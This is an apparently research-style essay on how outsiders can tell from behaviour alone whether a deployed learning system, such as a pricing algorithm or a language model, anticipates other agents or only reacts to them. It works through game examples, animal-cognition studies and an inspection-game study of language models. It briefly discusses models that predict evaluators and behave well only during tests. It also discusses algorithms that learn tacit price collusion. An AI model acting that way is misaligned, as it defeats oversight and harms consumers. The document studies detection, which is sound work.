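# Detecting from Outputs Alone That a Deployed Learning System Has Begun to Anticipate Other Agents

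## What separates anticipating other agents from reacting to them?

Companies use software that learns from results to make many repeated decisions, such as what to charge for a hotel room, how much to bid for an advertisement, when to sell a share and how to answer a customer. How well most of these systems do depends partly on the behaviour of other agents, human or automated. A system can react to those agents, adjusting to what has already happened, or anticipate them, predicting what they will do and acting on the prediction. Developers can look inside the software to see which it is doing, but regulators, rival firms and outside testers can usually observe only its behaviour.

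Two online sellers charge $40 for the same kettle. A rival cuts its price to $36, and within the hour both sellers' algorithms match it. One algorithm matches because doing so has earned more in the past than ignoring a cut, so training strengthened that response. The other predicts that the rival will try another cut next week if this one wins customers and will give up if it doesn't, so it matches to keep the rival from winning customers. Anyone collecting prices from the two websites would record the same price at the same time. The algorithms would behave differently only if a change in circumstances altered the prediction enough to change the second algorithm's response. For example, if the rival announced that it was closing on Friday, the second algorithm might let the cut pass because there would be no later cut to deter, while the first would still match it.

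Both algorithms are *deployed optimizers*, systems in real use that repeatedly choose actions to raise some score, such as profit, and may still be learning. The posted prices are part of their *behavioural trace*, the record an outsider can see. This record includes actions, their timing and the public circumstances, but not code, weights or internal states. The habitual matcher is a *reactive system*, which acts on past events and payoffs without predicting what other agents will do.

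There are two kinds of anticipation. A seller shows *first-order anticipation* if it predicts that the rival will charge $36 tomorrow and picks the most profitable reply to that price. The forecasting kettle seller shows *second-order anticipation* because it predicts how its own action will change what the rival does and uses that prediction to choose its action.

A system anticipates other agents only if it makes predictions about them. A seller that raises the price of fans because it forecasts a heatwave is predicting the weather, and may still be purely reactive towards its competitors. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or its goal. An anticipating system contains something that makes such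 predictions, while a reactive system goes from history to action without them. Economists who study learning in games make a similar distinction. *Learning with repeated-game strategies* contrasts belief-based models, in which players form beliefs about others from past play and maximise their expected payoff given those beliefs, with reinforcement-based models, in which a strategy becomes more likely because it has earned good payoffs.

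Here, *emergent* means only that the designer did not program the behaviour, not that it appeared suddenly or that the system is conscious of it. Programs that anticipate by design are old. In "fictitious play", a procedure from 1951, each player uses the frequencies of the other's past actions as its model of the other. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, by the finance economist Itay Goldstein, instead describes trading algorithms that learn by trial and error, keep a table of the expected payoff of each action in each state, and arrive at strategies that the people deploying them would not have envisioned. Goldstein calls the basic version "reactive Q-learning" because it only reacts to earlier outcomes. The "AI planning" version has extra structure that lets it anticipate later events and plan for them. The researchers supplied this ability to look ahead, but the way the algorithms used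 it was emergent. In simulated markets, the planning algorithms learned, without communicating, to push a price up together and then unwind their positions at a profit.

Anticipating others is neither harmful nor illegal in itself. A self-driving car has to predict what the next car will do, and a tutoring program has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood. *Algorithms and Competition*, a working paper from France's Autorité de la concurrence, points out that EU law lets companies adapt intelligently to what competitors do or can be expected to do; a violation requires some kind of communication between the companies. American law tolerates tacit collusion, in which firms coordinate prices by watching and matching one another without an agreement. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) gives the usual reasons for this tolerance, that parallel conduct is ambiguous evidence and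 that any rule against it would also deter efficient behaviour, but disputes that they hold for algorithms. Reacting can also be harmful. *AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes a "predictable agent", an algorithm that reacts predictably to market events. Such algorithms may reach collusive outcomes without an agreement by following a price leader and punishing deviations, neither of which requires a forecast.

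Whether a system anticipates other agents or only reacts to them matters to several kinds of overseer. A competition authority needs to know what keeps a price high, because expected retaliation and a failure to learn that undercutting is profitable call for different remedies. Singapore's competition commission warned in November 2026 that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices with competitors, according to Xinhua's *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers* (2026). A Singapore competition official expects no "smoking gun between human actors" in such cases, the regulatory news service MLex reported. Financial supervisors have a related difficulty with intent. Goldstein writes that regulators have relied on evidence of communication or intent when they pursue collusion among people, and that algorithms can reach the same outcome with neither. A prediction of how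 other traders will respond is probably the nearest thing to intent that a trading algorithm has. Evaluators of AI models face the risk that a model that predicts their response to bad behaviour may behave well only during the test. Goldstein counts it as an advantage of experiments on trading algorithms that the algorithms cannot tell the laboratory from the field, but evaluators of language models cannot assume the same.

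### A worked example: hide-and-seek

A very small game can show how far anticipatory and reactive behaviour overlap. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used it to test language models. Two players, a seeker and a hider, repeatedly choose Left or Right at the same time. The seeker earns +1 for matching the hider's choice and −1 otherwise, and the hider earns the opposite.

The hider in this example always counts where the seeker has searched so far and hides on the side with fewer searches, tossing a coin when the counts are equal. This rule is fictitious play, which is first-order anticipation by the definitions above. *Reading wild minds* tested a slightly more elaborate version against real primates, which looked for a fruit in one of two hands. One of their opponents tracked the changing frequency of their choices and hid the fruit where it predicted they would not look.

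Three seekers meet this hider in separate matches, and each opens with Left.

- The *win-stay/lose-shift player* repeats its last choice after a win and switches after a loss. It is reactive.
- The *tracker* counts where the hider has hidden and searches the commoner side. If the counts are level, it searches the side the hider used last. It shows first-order anticipation.
- The *misleader* knows the hider's rule. It also has a private side bet, invisible to spectators, that triples whatever it wins or loses in the last two rounds of every four. It shows second-order anticipation.

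We assume the coin lands Left whenever the hider needs to toss it in round 1 or 5, and Right in round 7, when only the win-stay/lose-shift match requires a toss. The table gives each seeker's search and public score, excluding the side bet.

| Round | Win-stay/lose-shift | Tracker | Misleader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left, +1 | Left, +1 | Left, +1 |
| 2 | Left, −1 | Left, −1 | Left, −1 |
| 3 | Right, +1 | Right, +1 | Right, +1 |
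| 4 | Right, +1 | Right, +1 | Right, +1 |
| 5 | Right, −1 | Right, −1 | Right, −1 |
| 6 | Left, +1 | Right, −1 | Right, −1 |
| 7 | Left, −1 | Left, +1 | Left, +1 |
| 8 | Right, +1 | Left, +1 | Left, +1 |
| Total | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The three columns are identical for five rounds, but the players choose for different reasons. In round 2, the win-stay/lose-shift player searches Left because Left has just won, and the tracker searches Left because the hider was there in the only round so far. The misleader correctly predicts that the hider will be on the Right but searches Left anyway. Its record is then two Lefts and no Rights, which guarantees that the hider will stay on the Right in rounds 3 and 4, when the side bet is running, and the misleader wins both. The other two players also win those rounds. The win-stay/lose-shift player moves Right after its loss and stays there after winning. The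 tracker searches Right in round 3 because it was the hider's latest choice, and in round 4 because it has become the hider's most common choice.

All three players lose in round 5 after two wins on the Right, but only the win-stay/lose-shift player switches in round 6. The tracker has seen the hider on the Right three times out of five, so one loss does not change its forecast. The misleader searches Right because it is deliberately losing again to prepare for rounds 7 and 8.

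The tracker and the misleader make the same moves in the first eight rounds and don't differ until round 11. If the coin falls Left in round 9, both search Left in rounds 9 and 10, winning one and losing one. By then the tracker has seen the hider six times on the Left and four on the Right, so it searches Left in rounds 11 and 12 and loses both. The misleader searches Right and wins both. The difference shows because a tracker with a long history is slow to change its prediction. An observer who stopped after ten rounds could not have told whether a player was wrong about the hider or steering it.

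The scores don't distinguish the three seekers either, since all stand at +2 after eight rounds. Xie and colleagues point out that in this game, distinct beliefs and reactive heuristics can produce the same choices and the same payoff, so good play is evidence of adaptation but does not by itself show that a player models its opponent. Part of the difficulty is that a choice between two actions reveals little about a seeker's beliefs. A seeker will search Right whether it puts the chance of Right at 51% or 99%.

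In behavioural economics, the misleader's tactic is called "teaching". *Game Theory of Mind* describes sophisticated players who choose strategies with poor short-run payoffs in order to change what their opponents do later. Whether teaching improves a player's total score depends on the game, and in this one it usually does not. Each deliberate loss widens the gap between the hider's two counts by one and each later win narrows it by one, so each sacrificed point wins back exactly one point. With level stakes, the misleader averages +1 over four rounds: 0 on the coin toss, then −1, +1 and +1. A seeker that always searched where the hider was about to be would average +2, from two coin tosses and two certain wins. The side bet triples the stakes in the last two rounds, which reverses the ranking: the misleader averages 0 − 1 + 3 + 3 = 5, and the seeker that takes every win averages 0 + 1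 + 0 + 3 = 4.

Theory suggests that sacrifice has more scope in games with more actions. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) considers an "optimizer" playing against a learner whose algorithm guarantees that, in the long run, it does about as well as the best single action would have done. When the learner has only two actions, the optimizer can gain almost nothing per round over what it would get by committing to a strategy in advance. When the learner has three, a planned sequence of play can gain a fixed amount more per round in some games, against a common class of these algorithms. Real sellers choose among many prices, so their situation is closer to the second case. Such planning can also be hard to do well. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) proves that, unless P = NP, no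 efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible plan in every game against a learner that best-responds to the whole history. A deployed system that anticipates will therefore often do so only roughly, which makes it even harder to recognise.

An observer who looks only for sacrifices will also miss some players that anticipate. Against this hider, the seeker that takes every win searches each side once in every pair of rounds, and so does a lot of alternating. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, found the same tendency in simulation: an agent that tracked frequencies tended to copy its opponent's moves, and an agent that anticipated such a tracker tended to alternate its own. Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026), in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, treat alternation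 as a marker of strategic thinking in a game where an employee decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to inspect. But a seeker with a fixed habit of going Left, Right, Left, Right would earn the same average against this hider, and it predicts nothing. (The psychologists' numbering differs from the one here. Devaine and colleagues count the depth of the beliefs that an agent attributes to its opponent, so their "0-ToM" agent, which attributes none and tracks frequencies, counts as first-order anticipation in the terms above.)

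### Three kinds of outside access

How much an observer can learn depends on what they can see and change. With *watching only*, the observer has just the behavioural trace, which in the hide-and-seek matches consists of the moves and the public scores. They have to wait for a round in which the candidate rules predict different moves, which is round 6 for one pair and round 11 for the other. Even then, they can only choose among the rules on their list. Fitting such rules to recorded play is a method in its own right, but the quality of its results is limited by which rules are on the list.

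*Watching with knowledge of costs or context* adds information about what the system stands to gain. A spectator who knew about the side bet would notice that the misleader's losses in rounds 2 and 6 came just before its most valuable wins. The timing is suggestive, but the tracker lost the same rounds, so the knowledge is more useful for deciding where to look next. In the kettle market, an authority that knew each seller's costs could tell whether $36 was below the cost of supplying the kettle. A seller that matches at a loss may be trying to influence the rival's future behaviour, but it may instead be clearing stock or following a badly written rule.

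*Probing* means changing the system's circumstances to see how it responds. If an experimenter moves the side bet to the first two rounds of every four and restarts the game, the misleader now has three points on offer in round 2, so it searches Right and takes them. The tracker and the win-stay/lose-shift player search Left and lose, as before, because nothing in their rules refers to the stakes. This one round separates the misleader from the other two, which ten rounds of watching could not do. An experimenter who also controlled the hider could separate the tracker from the win-stay/lose-shift player just as quickly, by keeping the hider on one side for several rounds and then moving it once.

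In a market, the corresponding probe is a *forced deviation*, in which the observer makes one seller depart from its settled price and records how the others respond. Researchers use it to look for retaliation among pricing algorithms. They can do this freely in a simulation, but an authority can seldom order a shop to cut its prices for an experiment, and in a live market the probe becomes part of the history from which every system keeps learning. The observer also has to know what to change. In the hide-and-seek match, the decisive probe was moving the side bet, which an observer unaware of the bet would have had no reason to try.

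## Can behaviour alone show which of the two a system is doing?

No record of behaviour, however long, can prove by itself that a system anticipates other agents. Suppose an observer records the decisions of a system that does anticipate. The observer can make a table with one row per decision, listing the action and the history before it, meaning everything the system could have observed up to that point. A system that only looked up the current history in this table and performed the action beside it would have left the same record without predicting anything. If the original system sometimes randomises, the rows can hold probabilities instead of single actions. Such a table exists for every finite record, so no finite record can rule out a reactive system (the *imitation argument*).

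A system that anticipates other agents also turns histories into actions. It makes a forecast on the way, but a behavioural trace contains only the history and the action. Conversely, a theorist may be able to fit beliefs and preferences even to a system that acts entirely at random, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*.

The argument shows only that a suitable table exists, not how a system would come to have it. For the hide-and-seek game, a table written after an eight-round match needs eight rows. A table written beforehand must cover every way the two players might move, so it needs one row for the start, four for the possible histories after one round, sixteen after two and so on, for a total of 21,845. For twenty rounds, the total is about 367 billion. Real reactive systems therefore follow much shorter rules, such as win-stay/lose-shift,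 that treat many histories alike, and a short rule can fail in situations that its designer or its training did not cover. An observer might exploit this by asking which explanation is simpler, watching the system in new situations, or deliberately changing its circumstances.

### Simplicity

Psychologists who study animals have argued about this problem since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states such as wanting or seeing to others. The alternative is that it responds only to behaviour and circumstances. Premack and Woodruff quipped that the ape could only be a mentalist because it was not intelligent enough to be a behaviourist. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, treated this as an appeal to simplicity and rejected it, because nobody had measured which ability demands more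 intelligence and a particular species does not necessarily use the simpler process. The appeal is also easy to reverse, since thinking about mental states requires an extra layer of representation.

Andrew Whiten suggested that an animal represents a mental state when it groups many causes and effects under one internal code. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) adopts this criterion. If an animal has five signs that a rival is watching and four ways to protect its food, linking every sign directly to every response takes twenty links, while routing them all through one variable that stands for "it can see me" takes nine. Such a variable reduces the number of links, but it need not be a forecast. A pricing algorithm could route all its responses through a running average of recent profits and still be purely reactive.

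Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent if assuming an objective makes its behaviour much shorter to describe. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues raise two objections in *Discovering Agents* (2022). First, the behaviour of a system with a single yes-or-no choice is already too short to compress. Second, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so the definition may count the rock as an agent. The second problem arises because the method considers only what the rock does, not what it would do if the pipe were wider.

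### Transfer: chimpanzees, goggles and ravens

An animal that has learned a rule about appearances should fail when the appearances change but the mental state behind them stays the same. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes a 1990 experiment in which Daniel Povinelli's group tested this with chimpanzees. One trainer, the Knower, was present while food went into one of four cups. Another, the Guesser, came in afterwards and pointed at one of the three wrong cups. Two chimpanzees learned to follow the Knower. In the transfer test, both trainers stayed in the room, but the Guesser had a bag over his head. The chimpanzees preferred the Knower's cup over the 30 trials, but a later analysis showed that they had chosen at chance level in the first five. They had probably learned a new rule about bags during the test. When a system keeps learning, only its first few responses to a new situation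 count as evidence of transfer.

Later experiments let a subordinate chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for hidden food. The subordinate was more likely to get the food if the dominant's door had been closed while a trainer hid it. But a dominant that watched the food being hidden may reach it faster and scare the subordinate off. The subordinate may also have learned that rivals it can see while the food is being hidden tend to win.

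Povinelli came to see the difficulty as a flaw in the logic of such tests. *Deconstructing the Raven's Theory of Mind* (Kuznar, Pavlic and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, restates this "logical problem". To represent that a rival can see the food, an animal must first keep track of where the rival is, where the food is and whether anything stands between them. Those facts are enough to choose the right action, so an explanation that uses only them predicts the same behaviour as one that adds that the animal represents what the rival sees. This problem is harder to answer than the basic imitation argument, because a rule about unobstructed lines is short and carries over to new rooms, rivals and barriers.

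Heyes proposed the "goggles test" to tell the two apart. An animal first tries on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that look the same from outside except for their colour. It then meets another individual wearing one of the pairs. The wearer's appearance doesn't show whether it can see, so the animal can tell only from its own experience with the goggles. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) reviews results from versions of the test. Eighteen-month-old infants followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more if they had worn a trick blindfold they could see through than if they had worn an ordinary one. Chimpanzees passed when the task was stealing food but not when it was following a gaze. Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 pet dogs with screens hidden inside coloured tunnels. The dogs remembered which tunnel they could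 see through but did not use this to work out what the experimenter could see, which shows that an animal can learn how the barriers work and still fail the test.

Even a participant who passes may only be reacting. *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* points out that a participant may have learned that people don't interact with objects behind opaque barriers, and may apply that rule without thinking about what anyone sees. The experimenters replaced the goggles with two telescopes inside a "cloaking device". Both had transparent lenses, but one made an object at a certain distance invisible, so the rule about opaque barriers no longer gave the answer.

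Bugnyar and colleagues adapted the goggles idea for ravens, which hide food and steal from one another's caches. Two rooms shared a wall with two windows, and each window had a cover with a peephole. The experimenters first recorded how each bird cached food either with a window open and another raven visible next door, or with the windows closed and the other raven only audible. They then taught each bird to look through a peephole, watch a person hide cheese in the next room and go in to find it. In the test, the windows were closed, one peephole was open, and a hidden loudspeaker played raven sounds. No other raven was there, so the bird had no gaze to follow.

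Nine of the ten ravens took the test (one was afraid of the peepholes). They finished their caches faster with the peephole open than with everything closed (p = 0.012) and returned less often to improve them (p = 0.024). Neither measure differed significantly between the peephole and open-window conditions, though the difference in speed was close to significant (p = 0.08), and with only nine birds this is weak evidence that they behaved the same way in both. The ravens did not avoid the part of the room the peephole overlooked, so they didn't seem to work out what a rival at the hole could see. Bugnyar and colleagues argue that general wariness of odd noises can't explain the results, because the birds kept caching and went back to look at their caches, holding back only from behaviour that would give a cache away.

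Kuznar and colleagues explained the result without referring to seeing. In their account, the raven hears another raven next door, where one spot has an unobstructed line to the cache. The other raven could be at that spot, so the first raven avoids handling the cache. Sound replaces sight as the sign that a rival is present, but the rest of the reasoning is the same as with the window open. The researchers also noted that all the birds tested had passed the peephole training, so it is unclear whether the training was necessary. If birds that had never looked through a peephole had been tested and had behaved the same way, the claim that ravens generalise from their own experience would have lost most of its support.

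In the sceptics' account, the raven predicts where a rival might be and acts on the prediction. By the definitions used here, this comes close to first-order anticipation, whether or not the raven has any concept of seeing. So the dispute over animal minds concerns a more advanced ability than an overseer of pricing software needs to detect. But the sceptics' method can also be used to challenge claims of first-order anticipation, since a rule like "hide food quickly when there's a hole and a raven call" involves no prediction.

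Neither side has conceded. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, argues that the field is stuck on intractable conceptual problems. Halina, in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, argues that the logical problem is only a version of the "theoretician's dilemma", the general puzzle of why a science needs unobservable entities if all they do is connect observations. If Halina is right, the objection counts no more against anticipation than against any other hidden cause.

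Heyes (2014) would accept a behavioural rule as a rival explanation only if it has or could have empirical support, whereas critics accept any rule they can imagine, with or without evidence that an animal follows such rules. Heyes also recommends replacing the other agent with an object. In one experiment, adults counted dots more slowly when a human figure on the screen faced only some of them, but an arrow pointing the same way slowed them just as much, so the effect may not show that they took account of what the figure saw. The equivalent test for a pricing algorithm would be to replace its rival with a fixed series of prices. If the algorithm's behaviour doesn't change, even after it has had time to learn that the prices no longer respond to it, it was probably not using a model of how the rival responds.

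### Changing how the world responds

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would switch to another policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A firm would set another price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left 30%. The model's three ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a "mechanism", the rule that determines it. The mechanisms are, respectively, the mouse's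 decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right.

The discovery procedure starts by varying one variable or mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and recording what else changes. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, a mouse that is aware of the change switches to the left. If the experimenter instead changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, the mouse also switches to the left, because aiming left now usually takes it right. The mouse's decision rule therefore depends on both the cheese and the ice.

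Next the experimenter cuts connections to find out why the mouse adapts. When its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position mattered to it only as a means of getting the cheese. When its choice no longer affects its position, it stops adapting to the cheese as well, so it had been adapting because of what its choice brought about. The procedure therefore classifies the choice as a decision, the cheese as the goal and the position as neither.

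This requires the experimenter to be able to set every variable and mechanism, including the mouse's decision rule. The guarantee of a correct answer also assumes that the mouse always responds optimally. Each change to a mechanism must last for many runs so that the mouse can adapt, because a change made in a single run shows only how the mouse acts under its existing rule. Measuring the rule the mouse settles on exactly would take infinitely many runs. An experimenter can measure it closely enough in a software simulation, but no authority could do so in a live market.

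The procedure also detects systems that learn about a change only through repeated trials. A mouse that learns where the cheese is by trial and error passes as easily as one that thinks about ice. The kettle seller that matches price cuts out of habit would also pass, if it is still learning and would stop matching once that became unprofitable. To tell this kind of learning from anticipation, an observer has to look at when the behaviour changes. A system that changes its behaviour at the first sign of new conditions, before experiencing any of their consequences, is either forecasting or following a rule that already covered them.

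Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether it is still being trained. A thermostat will not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most policies learned by trial and error once training has ended. An outsider who tests a pricing rule that no longer learns could therefore find no adaptation, even though training had tuned the rule to its rivals' reactions.

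Two of Kenton and colleagues' cases involve responses to other agents. In one, a system recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its user. If that model came from data on past users, a change in how recommendations alter people's opinions would change the model and then the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on people, although the system's designers might have used a user model precisely to avoid such influence. In the other case, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's reward, while the second agent's choice affects the first agent's reward. The first agent can gain only through how its policy changes the second agent's behaviour, which is pure second-order anticipation. The procedure misses this agent and labels its choice as chance, because its assumptions rule out strategies that work through another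 agent's decision rule.

### Recovering a predictive model by asking questions

Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a competent system must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract the model from the system's choices alone. The system must accept goals as instructions, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps the system must complete in sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the system must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible policy, so δ measures how far it may fall short. The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another and fully visible to the system, and its probabilities must not change over time.

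The extraction uses either-or goals. Suppose the mouse accepts instructions, and an observer wants to learn from it how slippery the ice is. The observer tells it to try to go right twenty times, returning to the middle each time, and to aim for either at most r successes or more than r. Its first action shows which it has chosen, and the observer repeats the test with different values of r. If the mouse's success rate is 75%, "more than 14" is the better bet, with a 62% chance, but "more than 15" has only a 41% chance, so a competent mouse switches to "at most 15". The observer can infer the 75% rate from the switch at 15 out of 20. If the rate were 60%, the mouse would switch at 12.

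For an imperfect system the switch is less sharp, and the theorem bounds the error. If P is the true probability of some outcome, the estimate differs from it by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.75, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.065. The error shrinks as the system gets better or handles deeper goals. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell with goal depth at the predicted rate.

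A short-sighted system, whose goals all concern the very next state, needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. The seeker choosing between Left and Right is in the same position. Richens and colleagues construct a system that is optimal for all such goals whatever the true probabilities are, so an observer can learn nothing about those probabilities from its choices. Choices between longer goals can reveal them, because small differences in a probability add up over many attempts and change which goal is more likely to be achieved.

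*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to systems that randomise and to environments that a system can only partly see. For systems that randomise, the proof needs δ below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the result requires a system to handle only a much smaller set of goals. The environment's probabilities must still stay fixed.

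None of this refutes the imitation argument, because a table of reactions large enough to meet the theorem's standard would pass every query, and an observer could read the same probabilities out of it. But the theorem does show that such a table already holds the information a forecaster would need. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that a policy encodes a model, not that the system uses the model, for example to plan.

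The theorem concerns a single agent, but it extends to some opponents. If a rival follows a fixed rule based on a limited memory that the system can see, the rival is part of the environment. The recovered probabilities then include how the rival will respond to each of the system's actions, which is what second-order anticipation requires. A hider that remembers only the last five searches would qualify. The hider in the earlier example would not, because it counts every search since the start and its counts can grow without limit. A rival that is itself learning is harder to handle because its responses to the same situation change over time. Treating the rival's memory as a hidden part of the environment might let Cifuentes's version cover some learners, but only if the memory is finite and can always return to an earlier state, which excludes learners that settle permanently.

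Deployed systems also rarely accept the necessary instructions. A pricing algorithm has one goal, profit, and nobody outside the company can set it a target of at most fifteen sales. A 2024 result by Richens and Everitt, summarised by Richens and colleagues, may be closer to what an overseer can test. It shows that a system that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Markets do change, but seldom in the ways an observer would choose for a test.

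### What each kind of access can identify

An observer who can only watch can rule out particular reactive rules, as in the hide-and-seek match, but can't rule out all of them. Knowing a system's circumstances helps the observer recognise informative events. If the kettle seller stops matching price cuts on the afternoon its rival announces that it is closing, the seller has changed its behaviour before learning what the change would earn. That points to a forecast, unless a programmer wrote a rule about closing-down sales.

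An observer can probe the system with an event that no programmer is likely to have foreseen, such as a forced deviation by one seller. The system's first responses show what it could already do, while later ones also reflect what it has learned since. A single probe can eliminate every rule that ignores what the observer changed, but not a rule that happens to cover it. The strength of a positive result as evidence of anticipation therefore depends on how often reactive systems also produce one. If the observer can repeat the changes and let the system retrain each time, they can map which outcomes it adapts to, but not determine whether it adapts by forecasting or by trial and error. An observer who can also set the system's goals can measure how much predictive information its policy contains. But no amount of outside access directly shows whether the system uses that information when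 it acts, because that depends on its internal workings.

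## What do moves in a repeated game reveal about a player's model of its opponent?

An observer who can only watch a system has to choose among candidate rules for how it plays. Researchers who study repeated games write each rule as an equation that takes the history of play and gives the probability of each possible next move. They then choose values for the equation's free parameters, such as how fast the player learns, that make the player's actual moves as probable as possible. An equation with more parameters can fit better by luck, so a fair comparison of the candidates penalises extra parameters or scores each equation on moves the researchers did not use to fit it.

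### Three accounts of the same employee

In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best to work if the employer inspects and to shirk otherwise. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play the employee and fitted three learning rules to their choices. In their version, working and shirking are equally good when the chance of inspection is one half.

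*Reinforcement learning* is purely reactive. The employee keeps a running value V for each action and, after working and earning a payoff R, updates the value of working:

V ← V + η(R − V)

The learning rate η lies between 0 and 1. When η is 0.3, each result moves the value 30% of the way towards the latest payoff. Nothing in the rule refers to the employer.

*Fictitious play* keeps a running estimate P of the chance that the employer will not inspect. If N is 1 when the employer has just skipped an inspection and 0 when it has just made one, the update is:

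P ← P + η(N − P)

The employee leans towards working when P is below one half and towards shirking when it is above. This is first-order anticipation.

*Influence play* adds a term for the effect of the employee's own last move:

P ← P + η(N − P) + κ(W − Q)

W is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if it shirked. Q is the employee's guess at how likely the employer thought the employee was to work. An employer that sees more work than it expected becomes less inclined to inspect, so P rises. The weight κ sets how strongly this affects P, and when κ is zero the equation reduces to fictitious play.

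Influence play is narrower than second-order anticipation as defined here, although Sohail and colleagues call it second-order. The employee allows for the influence its last move has already had, then picks the best reply for the coming round. It never gives up a point now to change what the employer does later. This makes it more like the seeker that takes every win in the hide-and-seek game than the misleader. None of the three equations describes a misleader, so a misleader playing the inspection game would be mislabeled.

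Fictitious play and influence play often make similar predictions. Suppose an employee puts P at 0.5, works, and finds that the employer did not inspect. With η at 0.3 and κ at 0.1, fictitious play raises P to 0.65. Influence play raises it to 0.73, because Q is 0.2 and the employee has just worked. If the employee's choices are fairly noisy (β = 0.1 in the researchers' choice rule), the probability of working in the next round is 29% under fictitious play and 20% under influence play, so a single choice is weak evidence. If influence play were the true rule and every round were as informative as this one, an observer would typically need about 150 rounds to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

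### People and language models in the inspection game

The experiments involved 251 people and 2,099 language-model agents. Each agent was a separate run of DeepSeek's chat model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. The researchers collected the agents' choices between August and October 2025, so the results do not describe current models.

In the inspection game, 67 people and 399 agents each played 150 rounds against an employer. The employer was a program that used influence play, with parameters taken from earlier human players, but the people believed they were playing a person. The agents saw the rules, the payoffs and the last ten rounds. Some also received a "Social Chain-of-Thought" prompt, which asked them to predict the employer's move before each choice.

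Sohail and colleagues compared the three rules with one another and with a memoryless employee that works at a fixed rate. They then ran the best-predicting rule from the start, letting it build its own history, to see whether it behaved like the players. The table shows how often real and simulated employees worked and how often they switched choices. It leaves out unprompted Gemini, for which no learning rule beat the memoryless employee.

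| Group | Best-predicting rule | Worked, observed | Worked, simulated | Switched, observed | Switched, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 33.6% | 35.2% | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34.3% | 32.4% | 53.1% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 4.8% | 59.1% | 4.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | Influence play | 46.6% | 43.6% | 69.6% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 66.2% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
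| DeepSeek, prompted | Fictitious play | 39.6% | 34.2% | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Gemini, prompted | Influence play | 23.4% | 26.1% | 22.3% | 29.2% |

Reinforcement learning fit DeepSeek's choices best, yet simulated employees following that rule worked in 66% of rounds, while the real agents worked in 1.4%. The published score implies that the rule gave each of DeepSeek's choices a probability of about 95% on average, but it made each prediction from the real history, and after a long run of shirking it is easy to predict more shirking. When the simulation continued from the rule's own choices, it drifted towards working. DeepSeek's agents shirked almost regardless of what happened, so they were not learning from payoffs. An observer who reported only the best-fitting rule would have wrongly called them reinforcement learners.

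Influence play reproduced people's rates of working and switching well, but it barely predicted their individual choices better than the memoryless employee did. The scores imply that influence play gave the average human choice a probability of about 54%, less than half a percentage point above the memoryless employee, while a coin toss would give 50%. For GPT-5 the gap was wider, about 57% against 53%. GPT-5 also earned about as much as people did, but it switched more often than influence play predicts, even though influence play was the best rule on the list.

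The prompt provides a partial check on the method, because an agent that has just written down a prediction has certainly made one. The method correctly classified all three prompted groups as anticipating players. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance, and Gemini significantly worse than chance. Influence play still fitted Gemini's choices best, so a good fit to influence play does not mean that a player predicts accurately.

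### Opponents that reason to different depths

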